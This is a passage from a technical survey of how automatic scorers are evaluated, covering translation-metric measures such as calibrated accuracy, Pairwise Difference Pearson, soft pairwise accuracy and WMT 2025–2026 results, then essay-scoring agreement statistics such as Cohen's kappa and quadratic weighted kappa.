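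$$\frac{1-q}{2} > q, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If $q$ is above one third, calibration can set a threshold slightly larger than the noise, which restores the original ties. The noisy version therefore gains on some data and loses almost nothing on the rest. Calibration can add ties to decimal scores but cannot remove them from whole-number scores.

Deutsch and colleagues argued that accuracy with ties has no systematic bias for or against ties, because breaking ties at random risks breaking correct ones. This holds for data like the English–German set, where more than half the pairs tie, but not for data with few ties. In the WMT test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, the share of tied pairs ranged from 15% to 53%, so this limitation matters in practice.

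One remedy is to choose the threshold on other data. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with BLEURT-20 on the 2021 and 2022 contests. For English–German, its accuracy changed by only about 2%. For Chinese–English, the threshold from one year did not suit the other, probably because 23% of pairs tied in 2021 and 41% in 2022. They defend calibrating on the test data itself, arguing that every scorer gets the same treatment and that other evaluations also optimize a setting on the test set. Perrella and colleagues reply that equal treatment still helps scorers with finer scores more. But when they chose thresholds on a separate 20% of the data, the rankings were also unstable, and the finer scorers were at a disadvantage when the share of ties differed. They still prefer separate data as the less bad option, and suggest that fixed thresholds based on what a score difference means might work better.

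### Scorers with missing information

Perrella and colleagues built three more sentinels by training a language model to predict human ratings from incomplete information. One received only the source sentence, one only the reference and one only the translation. The first two cannot assess the translation at all. The third can assess whether it reads well, but not whether it means the same thing as the source.

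The table gives their Pearson correlations with human ratings on the 2023 Chinese–English data.

| Scorer | All translations pooled | Within each input |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.506 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |

The pooled column was an official measure that year. All three sentinels beat COMET and GEMBA-MQM on it because, like the source-only scorer in the 2024 data, they had learned which inputs are hard to translate. Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing only translations of the same input, though they concede that this doesn't measure a scorer's ability to judge quality in absolute terms.

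The best trained scorers may have learned the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble had a correlation of 0.750 with the source-only sentinel, compared with 0.650 with human ratings. Some of this correlation with the sentinel is expected, since both are similar models trained on much the same ratings. But XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although raters had judged many such translations perfect or nearly perfect.

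Calibrated accuracy correctly gives the source-only and reference-only sentinels the lowest possible value, because they tie all translations of an input. The organizers of the 2024 contest kept this measure and dropped Pearson. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) includes the sentinels in the official ranking. The source-only and reference-only sentinels shared last place with one other entry. The translation-only sentinel came twelfth of 26, slightly ahead of CometKiwi, an established scorer that also uses the source.

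### Correlating the differences

The translation-only sentinel did even better on single English–German translations from 2024, where calibrated accuracy put it sixth. Dilanni and Deutsch see this as a sign that the measure gives too much weight to small differences. Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), is the one-number correlation of differences within inputs that came up earlier. With $i$ and $k$ for two systems and $j$ for the input, it is

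$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_j\sum_{i<k}(h_{ij}-h_{kj})(m_{ij}-m_{kj})}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_{i<k}(h_{ij}-h_{kj})^2\;\sum_j\sum_{i<k}(m_{ij}-m_{kj})^2}}$$

When every input has the same number of translations, this is the same as subtracting each input's average from its scores, in both columns, and computing one Pearson correlation on the results. It is undefined only if the scorer or the raters never score two translations of the same input differently, in which case Dilanni and Deutsch set it to 0.

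PDP needs no threshold for ties. If human raters tie a pair, the pair adds nothing to the numerator, but the scorer's squared difference is added to the denominator. A difference of 0.001 therefore barely lowers PDP, while a large one lowers it a lot. In the example with six outputs, PDP is 0.71 for scorer 1 and 0.83 for scorer 2. PDP ranks scorer 2 higher, although calibrated accuracy puts it far behind, because PDP treats the differences scorer 2 invents between tied outputs as imprecision rather than as six wrong answers.

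The formula also works for a scorer that only compares two translations. *PEAR* (2026) presents such a scorer and uses a Pearson correlation of differences to compare it with other scorers.

On the English–German data from 2024, PDP moved the translation-only sentinel from sixth place to sixteenth of 26. The sentinel fell from twelfth to twenty-first on Japanese–Chinese and rose from tenth to seventh on English–Spanish, though Dilanni and Deutsch consider the English–Spanish result less reliable because so many of the translations had perfect scores. The sentinel's correct rank is unknown, but it deserves some credit because fluency is part of quality.

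A second test used people as scorers, taking two further rounds of human ratings of the 2023 English–German translations. A measure might be expected to rank these human scores above any machine's. PDP ranked the two rounds first and second, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) had also ranked human raters among the scorers, and Dilanni and Deutsch cite it as evidence that existing measures fail to put people first. The expectation that people should come first is open to doubt because, as with the summary labellers, a model that has learned the typical judgement can agree with one rater more often than a second rater does.

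The measures differ most clearly in a test with artificial scorers, each of which counts only one category of the errors that raters marked. The 2024 English–German data contain 1,884 punctuation errors, worth 262 points in total, and 39 translations too garbled to analyse, worth 975 points in total.

| Artificial scorer | Calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only punctuation errors | 0.526 (3rd of 23) | 0.038 (15th) |
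| Counts only garbled translations | 0.431 (16th) | 0.459 (2nd) |

A misplaced comma can break a tie between two otherwise equal translations, and accuracy gives that pair the same weight as one in which a translation is unusable. Across all 23 categories, the Spearman correlation between a scorer's result and the average seriousness of its errors was 0.74 for PDP and 0.30 for accuracy. The correlation with the number of errors was 0.40 for PDP and 0.66 for accuracy. PDP is therefore more useful to a developer who mainly wants to avoid serious errors, and accuracy to one who needs to choose correctly between two good translations.

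## The 2025 and 2026 translation evaluation campaigns

In its 2025 contest, WMT kept calibrated accuracy as the measure for single translations and used soft pairwise accuracy, a refinement of pairwise accuracy, for whole systems. LLM judges did best at ranking systems, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which are not trained on human ratings, did best at comparing translations of the same text.

### The 2025 task

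Lavie and colleagues tested 48 scorers on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. The test was harder than in earlier years because an automatic difficulty estimator chose the source texts and each item was a passage of about 100 words instead of a sentence (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). To save effort, raters scored only the half of the passages whose translations differed most between systems.

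Raters evaluated 14 language pairs with Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking errors and scoring each translation on the 0-to-100 slider. They used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. Each ESA translation received two sets of ratings, so researchers can test how well the second set predicts the first and use the result as a human baseline for automatic scorers.

The organisers ran overlap scores, older trained metrics and two sentinels alongside the contestants' entries. They also used the same short prompt to ask 12 general language models for a whole-number score from 0 to 100.

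### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain pairwise accuracy marks the scorer right or wrong on each pair of systems. If two systems are almost equally good, their order in the human ratings is partly luck, so the scorer's mark for that pair is too. Thompson and colleagues proposed a soft version that compares how certain the order is under the scorer with how certain it is under the human ratings.

It measures confidence with a p-value from a permutation test. Suppose raters prefer system P to system Q by 1, 2 and 3 points on three inputs. If the systems were equally good, the labels P and Q would be interchangeable on each input. There are eight ways to swap or keep the labels, and only the original labeling gives P a total lead of 6 points, so $p$ is 1/8. With real data, the researchers draw 1,000 random labelings instead of listing them all. A $p$ near 0 means P is reliably better, a $p$ near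 1 means Q is, and 0.5 means the data show no difference.

With $p^h_{ik}$ for the human ratings of systems $i$ and $k$, $p^m_{ik}$ for the scorer's numbers and $N$ systems, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\Big(1-\big|p^h_{ik}-p^m_{ik}\big|\Big)$$

Rounding every $p$ to 0 or 1 first turns this into plain pairwise accuracy. The table shows the difference for single pairs.

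| Human $p$ | Scorer's $p$ | Plain accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, neither the human ratings nor the scorer can separate the systems, so it hardly matters that they rank them in opposite orders. In the second, the scorer ranks the right system higher, but almost by chance. In the third, the scorer's confidence is far higher than the human ratings justify.

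SPA has no fixed chance level. A scorer with a $p$ of 0.5 for every pair scores at least 0.5 on each, and more where the human ratings are also inconclusive. SPA also depends on the size of the test, because with more inputs most p-values move towards 0 or 1 and SPA approaches plain pairwise accuracy.

Thompson and colleagues tested the stability of soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) on six sets of translations from the 2022 and 2023 contests. They removed translation systems at random and compared the resulting rankings of scorers with the original. SPA's ranking changed less than plain pairwise accuracy's on all six sets. When they reduced the number of inputs, SPA also gave narrower confidence intervals for the two strong scorers they examined. On average, SPA found 31% more statistically significant differences between scorers. For English–German in 2022, it found significant differences between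 163 of the 210 pairs of scorers, compared with 108 for plain pairwise accuracy.

These tests show that SPA is precise, but not that its ranking is correct, because nobody knows the true order of the scorers. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that replacing SPA with plain accuracy barely changed the values but cut the number of distinguishable ranks from 20 to 10. SPA has since spread to speech translation. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a yearly conference on spoken language translation, uses SPA for systems and Kendall's $\tau_b$ for single translations.

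### Different winners at the two levels

The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references written by professional translators. The system column shows SPA, and the item column shows calibrated accuracy among translations of the same passage.

| Scorer | Type | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge built on a reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.549 |
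| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | overlap score | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | overlap score | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | trained metric | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | trained metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | trained, incomplete input | 0.572 | 0.494 |
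| Sentinel, source only | trained, incomplete input | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Lavie and colleagues call the item-level result surprising and offer only possible causes. The texts were difficult and long, each language pair had fewer items than before, and the languages and the quality of the translations varied more. The learned metrics were trained mostly on ratings of single sentences, so long passages may have hurt their performance in particular.

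Ties explain much of the LLM judges' poor showing. Judges that return whole numbers tend to reuse a few of them, as GEMBA-GPT-4 did in 2022, while people with a 0-to-100 slider rarely give two translations the same score. Since calibrated accuracy is never below the share of human ties, Llama 4 Maverick's average of 0.176 means that people tied at most 18% of pairs on average. Random decimal scores would order half of the remaining pairs correctly and average at least 0.41. Claude 4 ranked whole systems very well but averaged only 0.352, so it must have tied many pairs that people did not. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that GEMBA-v2 uses a smaller model than GPT-4.1 but scores each translation ten times and combines the results. That gives it finer scores, and its item-level accuracy is higher than GPT-4.1's.

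Much of the remaining lead of the overlap and embedding scores comes from one language pair. The organisers wanted translations into Egyptian Arabic, but systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, and raters gave many of these translations very low scores. A metric that compares words with an Egyptian reference can pick up the mismatch. BERTScore's item-level accuracy for Arabic was 0.672, while GEMBA-v2 and MetricX-25-Ref got 0.370, the same as the sentinel metric, which does not use the translation. Leaving Arabic out of the published averages gives 0.558 for TASER-Ref, 0.555 for YiSi-1, 0.552 for MetricX-25-Ref, 0.549 for chrF and 0.544 for both BERTScore and COMET-22. YiSi-1 still does well on the other 13 pairs, but the overlap and embedding scores no longer lead as a group.

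Metrics that rely on a reference agree less with human ratings when the reference is poor. Raters ranked the reference above every machine translation in five language pairs, but around the middle in three others (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). YiSi-1's average SPA was 0.163 lower in the second group than in the first, and BLEU's was 0.151 lower. GPT-4.1, which was not given a reference, dropped by only 0.030, and several weaker LLM judges improved.

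Lavie and colleagues also estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for a developer to be 80% confident that people would see a significant difference: 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 points for GPT-4.1. Much smaller gaps in scores, such as 0.87 points for BLEU and 1.5 for GPT-4.1, were usually statistically significant, so statistical significance in a scorer's results is weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

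### The second human as a scorer

The second set of ratings arrived too late for a complete analysis, so the organisers' main results use only the first. They also evaluated the second set as a scorer in a narrower test of how well each scorer found catastrophic translations, defined as those the first raters scored below 10. They measured this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at each scorer's best threshold.

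| Scorer | Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98% | 86% | 78% | 46% | 24% | 13% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% | 61% | 49% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 74% | 39% | 54% | 23% | 15% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 42% | 30% | 44% | 18% | 12% |
| Sentinel, source only | 76% | 8% | 18% | 26% | 14% | 13% |

People were far better in the first three languages, where systems often used the wrong dialect, language or script. In Arabic, many scorers got 76%, the same as the source-only sentinel, probably by flagging every translation. If so, about 61% of the translations were catastrophic, since flagging everything would then give an F1 of $2 \times 0.61/(1+0.61) = 0.76$. Claude 4's 77% is therefore barely better than flagging everything, and GPT-4.1's 84% is a modest gain.

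In Icelandic and Russian, the best LLM judges predicted the first raters' ratings slightly better than the second raters did. As with the summary labellers, the agreement between two people is not an upper limit on how well a scorer can agree with one of them.

Scoring the metrics against the second ratings instead of the first tests whether the main result depends on one set of raters. Twelve language pairs have both references and second ratings. On these, GPT-4.1's average SPA is 0.84 and YiSi-1's is 0.78 with either set of ratings. At item level, GPT-4.1 gets 0.49 against the first ratings and 0.50 against the second, and YiSi-1 gets 0.57 against both. GPT-4.1's lead on SPA and YiSi-1's lead at item level are therefore not due to one set of raters.

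Results for individual language pairs are less reliable. For English–Japanese, YiSi-1 has a higher SPA than GPT-4.1 against the first ratings (0.836 versus 0.761) but a lower one against the second (0.734 versus 0.758). For English–Maasai, GPT-4.1, MetricX-25 and the source-only sentinel all have an item-level accuracy of 0.673 against the second ratings, so the test could not distinguish a strong judge from one that ignores the translation.

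### Systems tuned on the scorer

Some developers train their translation systems to maximize an automatic score or use the score for best-of-$N$ selection. The score then rises more than the quality does, as it did for the summarizers trained on a reward model. Kocmi and colleagues warned of this when they published their automatic ranking of the 2025 systems. They had combined trained metrics with LLM judges to reduce the problem, but some teams had already used one of those judges as a training reward.

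Lavie and colleagues measured the effect on the scorers by recalculating SPA without the systems that might have been tuned, which left mostly general language models and public translation services.

| Scorer | All systems | Only systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
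| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |

BLEU leads COMET-22 by 0.061 on the full set and trails it by 0.001 on the smaller one. Few developers still tune their systems for BLEU, so its figure hardly changes between the two sets. The translation-only sentinel gained even more than COMET-22 on the smaller set, though developers are unlikely to tune for it. The sentinel was trained on similar ratings to COMET-22 and uses a similar model, so translations tuned to score well on one trained metric may also score well on similar metrics.

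Automatic scores also determined which systems the raters saw. Kocmi and colleagues first took the eight best-scoring systems among those with open weights, public training data and at most 20 billion parameters. They then added the best-scoring remaining systems, usually to reach a total of 18. A system that people would have rated highly could miss the human evaluation because its automatic scores were too low, much as BLEU had filtered Microsoft's models. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in training it.

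### Which systems are in the pool

The choice of systems can favour some scorers even if nobody tunes anything. Human error counts combine adequacy errors, which change the meaning, with fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. If the systems under test differ mainly in adequacy, so do their total scores, and scorers that are sensitive to meaning look best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express this lean as a number:

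$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of adequacy penalties}}{\text{variance of adequacy penalties} + \text{variance of fluency penalties}}$$

Both variances are across systems. The effect is easy to see with two invented pools of three systems each.

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 6 |
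| F | 1 | 7 | 8 |

In the pool of A, B and C, $\beta$ is 0.9. A scorer that detects only adequacy errors orders all three pairs correctly, and one that detects only fluency errors gets all three wrong. The pool of D, E and F has the same totals, but $\beta$ is 0.1. The fluency scorer now orders all three pairs correctly, and the adequacy scorer gets all three wrong.

Real pools are less extreme, but Shayegh and Kazemi find that the lean differs substantially between WMT data sets, for example between Hebrew–English in 2023 and Japanese–Chinese in 2024. Earlier work treated the imbalance as a bias and added synthetic systems to reduce it. Shayegh and Kazemi object that the balance among all real translation systems is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of the imbalance is a bias. They therefore let the researcher choose $\beta$ instead of adding synthetic systems.

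The method gives each real system a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each pair of systems counts toward SPA in proportion to the product of its two weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same $\beta$, so an algorithm finds the set with the smallest $\sum_k w_k^2$, which is the closest to equal weighting. The inverse of that sum indicates how many systems substantially influence the result.

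For any two systems, the balance is the squared difference in adequacy divided by the sum of the squared differences in adequacy and fluency. Weighting the systems can achieve a target balance only if the target lies between the lowest and highest of these pairwise values. Every pair among A, B and C has a value of 0.9, so no weights could change that pool's balance. If all six systems are included with equal weights, $\beta$ is 0.5.

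A medical publisher might choose a high $\beta$, because a wrong dose matters more than an awkward sentence. A developer could also compare rankings at several values of $\beta$ to see whether a scorer's lead depends on the mix of systems.

### The share of annotation a scorer saves

Agreement measures treat a scorer as a replacement for human raters. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) instead considers using the two together. People rate some outputs, the scorer rates many more, and the researcher combines the two sets of ratings. The paper's measure, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR), estimates how much human work the scorer saves.

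Take two translation systems. For input $j$, let $y_j$ be the difference between their human scores and $f_j$ the difference between the scorer's numbers. With human ratings for $L$ inputs, the plain estimate of the true difference is the average of $y_j$, and its variance is $\text{Var}(y)/L$. If the scorer has also graded $U$ further inputs without human ratings, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\big(y_j-\lambda f_j\big) + \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_j$$

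The scorer's numbers enter once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so any bias in them cancels on average. When $U$ is much larger than $L$, the second sum hardly varies, and the variance is close to $\text{Var}(y-\lambda f)/L$. The best $\lambda$ is the slope of the regression line of $y$ on $f$, which leaves

$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) \approx \frac{(1-r^2)\,\text{Var}(y)}{L}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between $y$ and $f$. The researcher gets the same precision as before from only $(1-r^2)L$ rated inputs, so the scorer saves a share $r^2$ of the human ratings. PPSR is the average of $r^2$ over all pairs of systems.

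If the scorer's correlation with human ratings is 0.63, about 40% fewer rated inputs are needed, so 120 give the same precision as 200 without the scorer. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number by only 9%. Both figures assume that the scorer also grades many unrated inputs. With $L$ rated inputs and $U$ unrated ones, the variance falls by a share of $r^2\,U/(L+U)$. For 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones, a correlation of 0.63 therefore reduces the variance by 32% instead of 40%.

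A high PPSR does not mean that the scorer agrees with people. PPSR squares the correlation, so a scorer that tends to give higher scores to whatever people dislike gets the same PPSR as one with an equally strong positive correlation. The correlation also ignores any constant error in favour of one system. Suppose people prefer P to Q by 1, 2 and 3 points on three inputs, and the scorer's differences are −3, −2 and −1. The scorer scores Q higher every time, yet $r$ and PPSR are both 1. The combined estimate is still correct, because the rated inputs show that the scorer's differences are always 4 points too low. On the same numbers, Pairwise Difference Pearson is −0.71 and SPA is 0.125.

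Gao and colleagues tested the method by resampling six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024 and calculating 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined estimate contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. MetricX saved much more human work than BLEU, but even BLEU saved some.

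PPSR also separated scorers better than the system-level measures. For English–German in 2022, it found significant differences in 412 of 465 pairs of scorers, compared with 355 for Pearson on system averages and 306 for SPA. Its rankings were closest to those of Pairwise Difference Pearson, which also uses differences on the same input. Gao and colleagues do not propose PPSR as a replacement for the other measures, because it measures something different. A developer without human ratings for new outputs needs a scorer that agrees with people, whatever its PPSR. Gao and colleagues also do not account for disagreement between raters, and they have tried the method only on translation.

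### The 2026 task

WMT (2026) changed the ratings and the references in its latest contest. Raters still use ESA, but the ratings are contrastive, meaning that a rater sees three translations of the same passage together. Direct comparison should make small differences easier to notice, but it may also make a translation's score depend on which two systems' translations appear beside it. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), an account of one of the entries, notes that nobody could know in advance how the new method would affect the results.

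One part of the contest used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two columns of yes-or-no answers, to measure how well scorers identified translations without errors. An LLM judge that returns a number needs a threshold for "no errors", and the best threshold for the 2025 ratings might not suit contrastive ones. Garland and Berger therefore looked for prompts whose coefficient stayed nearly the same over a range of thresholds, even if another prompt had a higher maximum.

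In 2025, professional translators wrote the references from scratch. In 2026, the references were machine translations that people had corrected or an automatic process had selected. A corrected translation usually keeps much of the machine's wording, so overlap scores may favour the system that produced it and similar systems. The success of YiSi-1 and chrF in 2025 may not carry over to such references.

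Kim and colleagues found an early sign that corrected machine translation differs from ordinary human translation. They used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, prompting it to look separately for errors of fluency, accuracy and consistency. Six of the 21 language pairs included corrected machine translations, which the judge always ranked first or second, with an average rank of 1.3. Seven pairs included translations that people had written from scratch, and their average rank was 13.3. In the two pairs that had both kinds, the corrected translation ranked first and the one written from scratch ranked fifteenth. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or the judge may penalise the freer choices of a human translator. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings yet, so they could not tell which.

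They also compared their judge with and without the consistency check. The check changed 10.1% of the scores for individual translations but left the order of the systems unchanged, so the system ranking alone would not show its effect.

*Hy-MT3* cites the organisers' findings paper on the 2026 contest, which is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". That would be a change from 2025, when the organisers prompted five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. Those models had SPA values between 0.53 and 0.67, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4.1.

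## Essay scores and agreement on an ordinal scale

Most measures used in translation test whether a scorer ranks outputs or systems correctly. An essay-marking program has to get the mark itself right, because a student may pass or fail by it. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, argue that correlation is the wrong test for these programs because it ignores constant errors, such as marking every essay one point too high. Essay researchers therefore prefer measures of agreement on the mark. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, reports that quadratic weighted kappa is the most common measure, followed by Pearson and Spearman correlations.

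### Exact and adjacent agreement

Examiners usually mark essays in whole numbers on a short scale, and on important tests two people mark each essay. Besides exact agreement, researchers report adjacent agreement, the share of essays whose two marks differ by no more than one point. According to *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* (2000), many writing tests traditionally reported only one of these figures.

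Suppose a person and a machine both mark 100 essays from 1 to 3.

| Human mark | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 70 | 15 | 100 |

The two marks match on 10 + 50 + 10 essays, so exact agreement is 70%. No essay is off by two points, so adjacent agreement is 100%. That is weak evidence, because on a three-point scale only marking a 1 as a 3 or a 3 as a 1 lowers adjacent agreement. A machine that gave every essay a 2 would also have 100% adjacent agreement, and its exact agreement would be 60%.

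### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. If $P_o$ is the observed exact agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of essays to which the person and the machine give mark $k$. "Chance" has a particular meaning here. It is the agreement that would result if both markers kept their own proportions of 1s, 2s and 3s but handed them out at random.

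In the table, $P_e$ = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.48, so kappa is 0.22/0.52, or 0.42. For the machine that always answers 2, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.60 and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

### Why the weights are squared

Cohen's kappa counts a 3 marked as a 1 as no worse than a 3 marked as a 2. In 1968 Cohen added weights for the size of the disagreement. With $O_{ij}$ for the observed share of essays that the person marks $i$ and the machine marks $j$, $E_{ij}$ for the share expected by chance and $K$ for the number of categories, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is

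$$\text{QWK} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

The factor $(K-1)^2$ cancels, leaving the mean squared error of the machine's marks in the numerator and, in the denominator, the mean squared error those marks would have on average if they were shuffled among the essays. In the table, 30 essays are off by one point, so the numerator is 0.30. After shuffling, 46% of essays would be off by one on average and 6% by two, so the denominator is 0.46 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.70. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.70, or 0.57. For a machine that gives every essay a 2, shuffling changes nothing, so QWK is 0.

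Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalizes large misses disproportionately. This suits essays, because careful markers often differ by a point, but a larger gap suggests that someone has misread the essay or the instructions. Linear weights grow only in proportion to the gap, so they don't add this extra penalty. Yannakoudakis and Cummins simulated scoring systems with the same total error concentrated in progressively fewer, larger misses. QWK fell as the misses grew, while linearly weighted kappa rose slightly.

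Squared weights also connect kappa with more familiar statistics. If $r$ is the Pearson correlation, $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and machine marks, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are their means, the formula becomes

$$\text{QWK} = r\cdot\frac{2\,s_h s_m}{s_h^2+s_m^2+(\bar h-\bar m)^2}$$

The fraction is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if both the means and the spreads match. So when the correlation is positive, QWK can't exceed it. In the table, the means are equal and the spreads are close, so QWK is just below the correlation of 0.58. Like Pearson's correlation, QWK assumes equal steps between marks, so it is not a purely ordinal measure.

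### The acceptance criteria

The best-known standards for essay scoring come from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set them out for high-stakes tests in which a machine marks alongside people. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarize the three numerical criteria in common use:

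- QWK or the correlation between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. Researchers call this difference degradation.
- The standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the machine's average mark and the human average divided by the standard deviation of the marks, should be less than 0.15.

The threshold is 0.70 because a machine whose marks correlate at 0.70 with the human marks accounts for about half of their variance (0.70² = 0.49). This reasoning does not strictly apply to QWK, whose square is not a share of variance. The degradation limit allows for the difficulty of the marking task, since a QWK of 0.72 is less impressive if two human markers reach 0.90 with each other. The limit on the mean difference detects a machine that is too generous or too harsh overall.

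Williamson and colleagues also wanted evidence beyond agreement, such as how the marks relate to independent measures of ability, whether they generalize to other tasks, and how they affect different groups of test takers. ETS's study of its marking program, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), compares the program's marks with outside measures as well as human marks. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study*, on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement, QWK and the standardized mean difference among its metrics.

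### Bias, spread and the number of categories

QWK combines several kinds of error into one number, which makes it hard to interpret. Scorers B and C from the earlier example with five outputs both have a QWK of 0.80, although B makes ranking errors and C's only error is a constant offset.

On a long scale, a systematic error may lower QWK only slightly. If human marks have a standard deviation of 3 points and a machine always adds 1 to them, QWK is 18/19, or 0.95, even though every mark is wrong. The machine would meet the 0.70 criterion and fail only on the standardized mean difference, which is 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.63, as in the table of 100 essays, the same error would lower QWK to 0.44.

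The spread of the marks affects QWK even without bias. When the human and machine marks have the same mean and the same standard deviation $s$, QWK is $1-\text{MSE}/(2s^2)$, so the same errors lower QWK more when the marks are bunched together. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, show this with a table of machine and human marks from 0 to 3. They swapped two counts on its diagonal so that most of the matching marks were at one end of the scale instead of in the middle. Every disagreement stayed the same, but QWK rose from 0.599 to 0.855.

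Doewes and colleagues also give an example, which they call a paradox, in which both markers award a 9 to nearly all of 1,000 essays. The markers differ on only four essays, which is 99.6% exact agreement (the paper prints 99.8%), yet QWK is 0.49. The low QWK is also a fair warning. Only five essays did not get a 9 from both markers, and the markers disagree on four of those, so the data contain too little variation to show whether the machine can tell a good essay from a bad one.

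The number of categories also affects QWK. Doewes and colleagues trained models on ASAP, a public set of essays with eight writing tasks and two human markers per essay. For the first task, one model had a QWK of 0.66 when the target was the mean of the two human marks and 0.74 when it was their sum. A developer could therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance by changing only the target. Doubling every mark in both sets of scores would leave QWK unchanged, so the difference probably comes from rounding. The mean of a 3 and a 4 is 3.5, which has to be rounded to a whole number, while their sum is 7 and needs no rounding.

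Unweighted kappa moved in the opposite direction, because exact matches are rarer on a longer scale. With their strongest model, it fell from 0.53 for the mean to 0.35 for the sum, while linearly weighted kappa hardly changed (0.61 and 0.60). Doewes and colleagues therefore consider linear weights the best protection against changes of scale, though users would need a new threshold to replace 0.70. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) adds that QWK is also unstable or misleading on small data sets.

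Yannakoudakis and Cummins go further and advise against any version of Cohen's kappa. In one of their examples, two machines pass or fail 100 essays, of which human raters passed 80.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, of the 80 essays people passed | 20 | 60 |
| Passes, of the 20 essays people failed | 0 | 15 |
| Exact agreement | 40% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0 |

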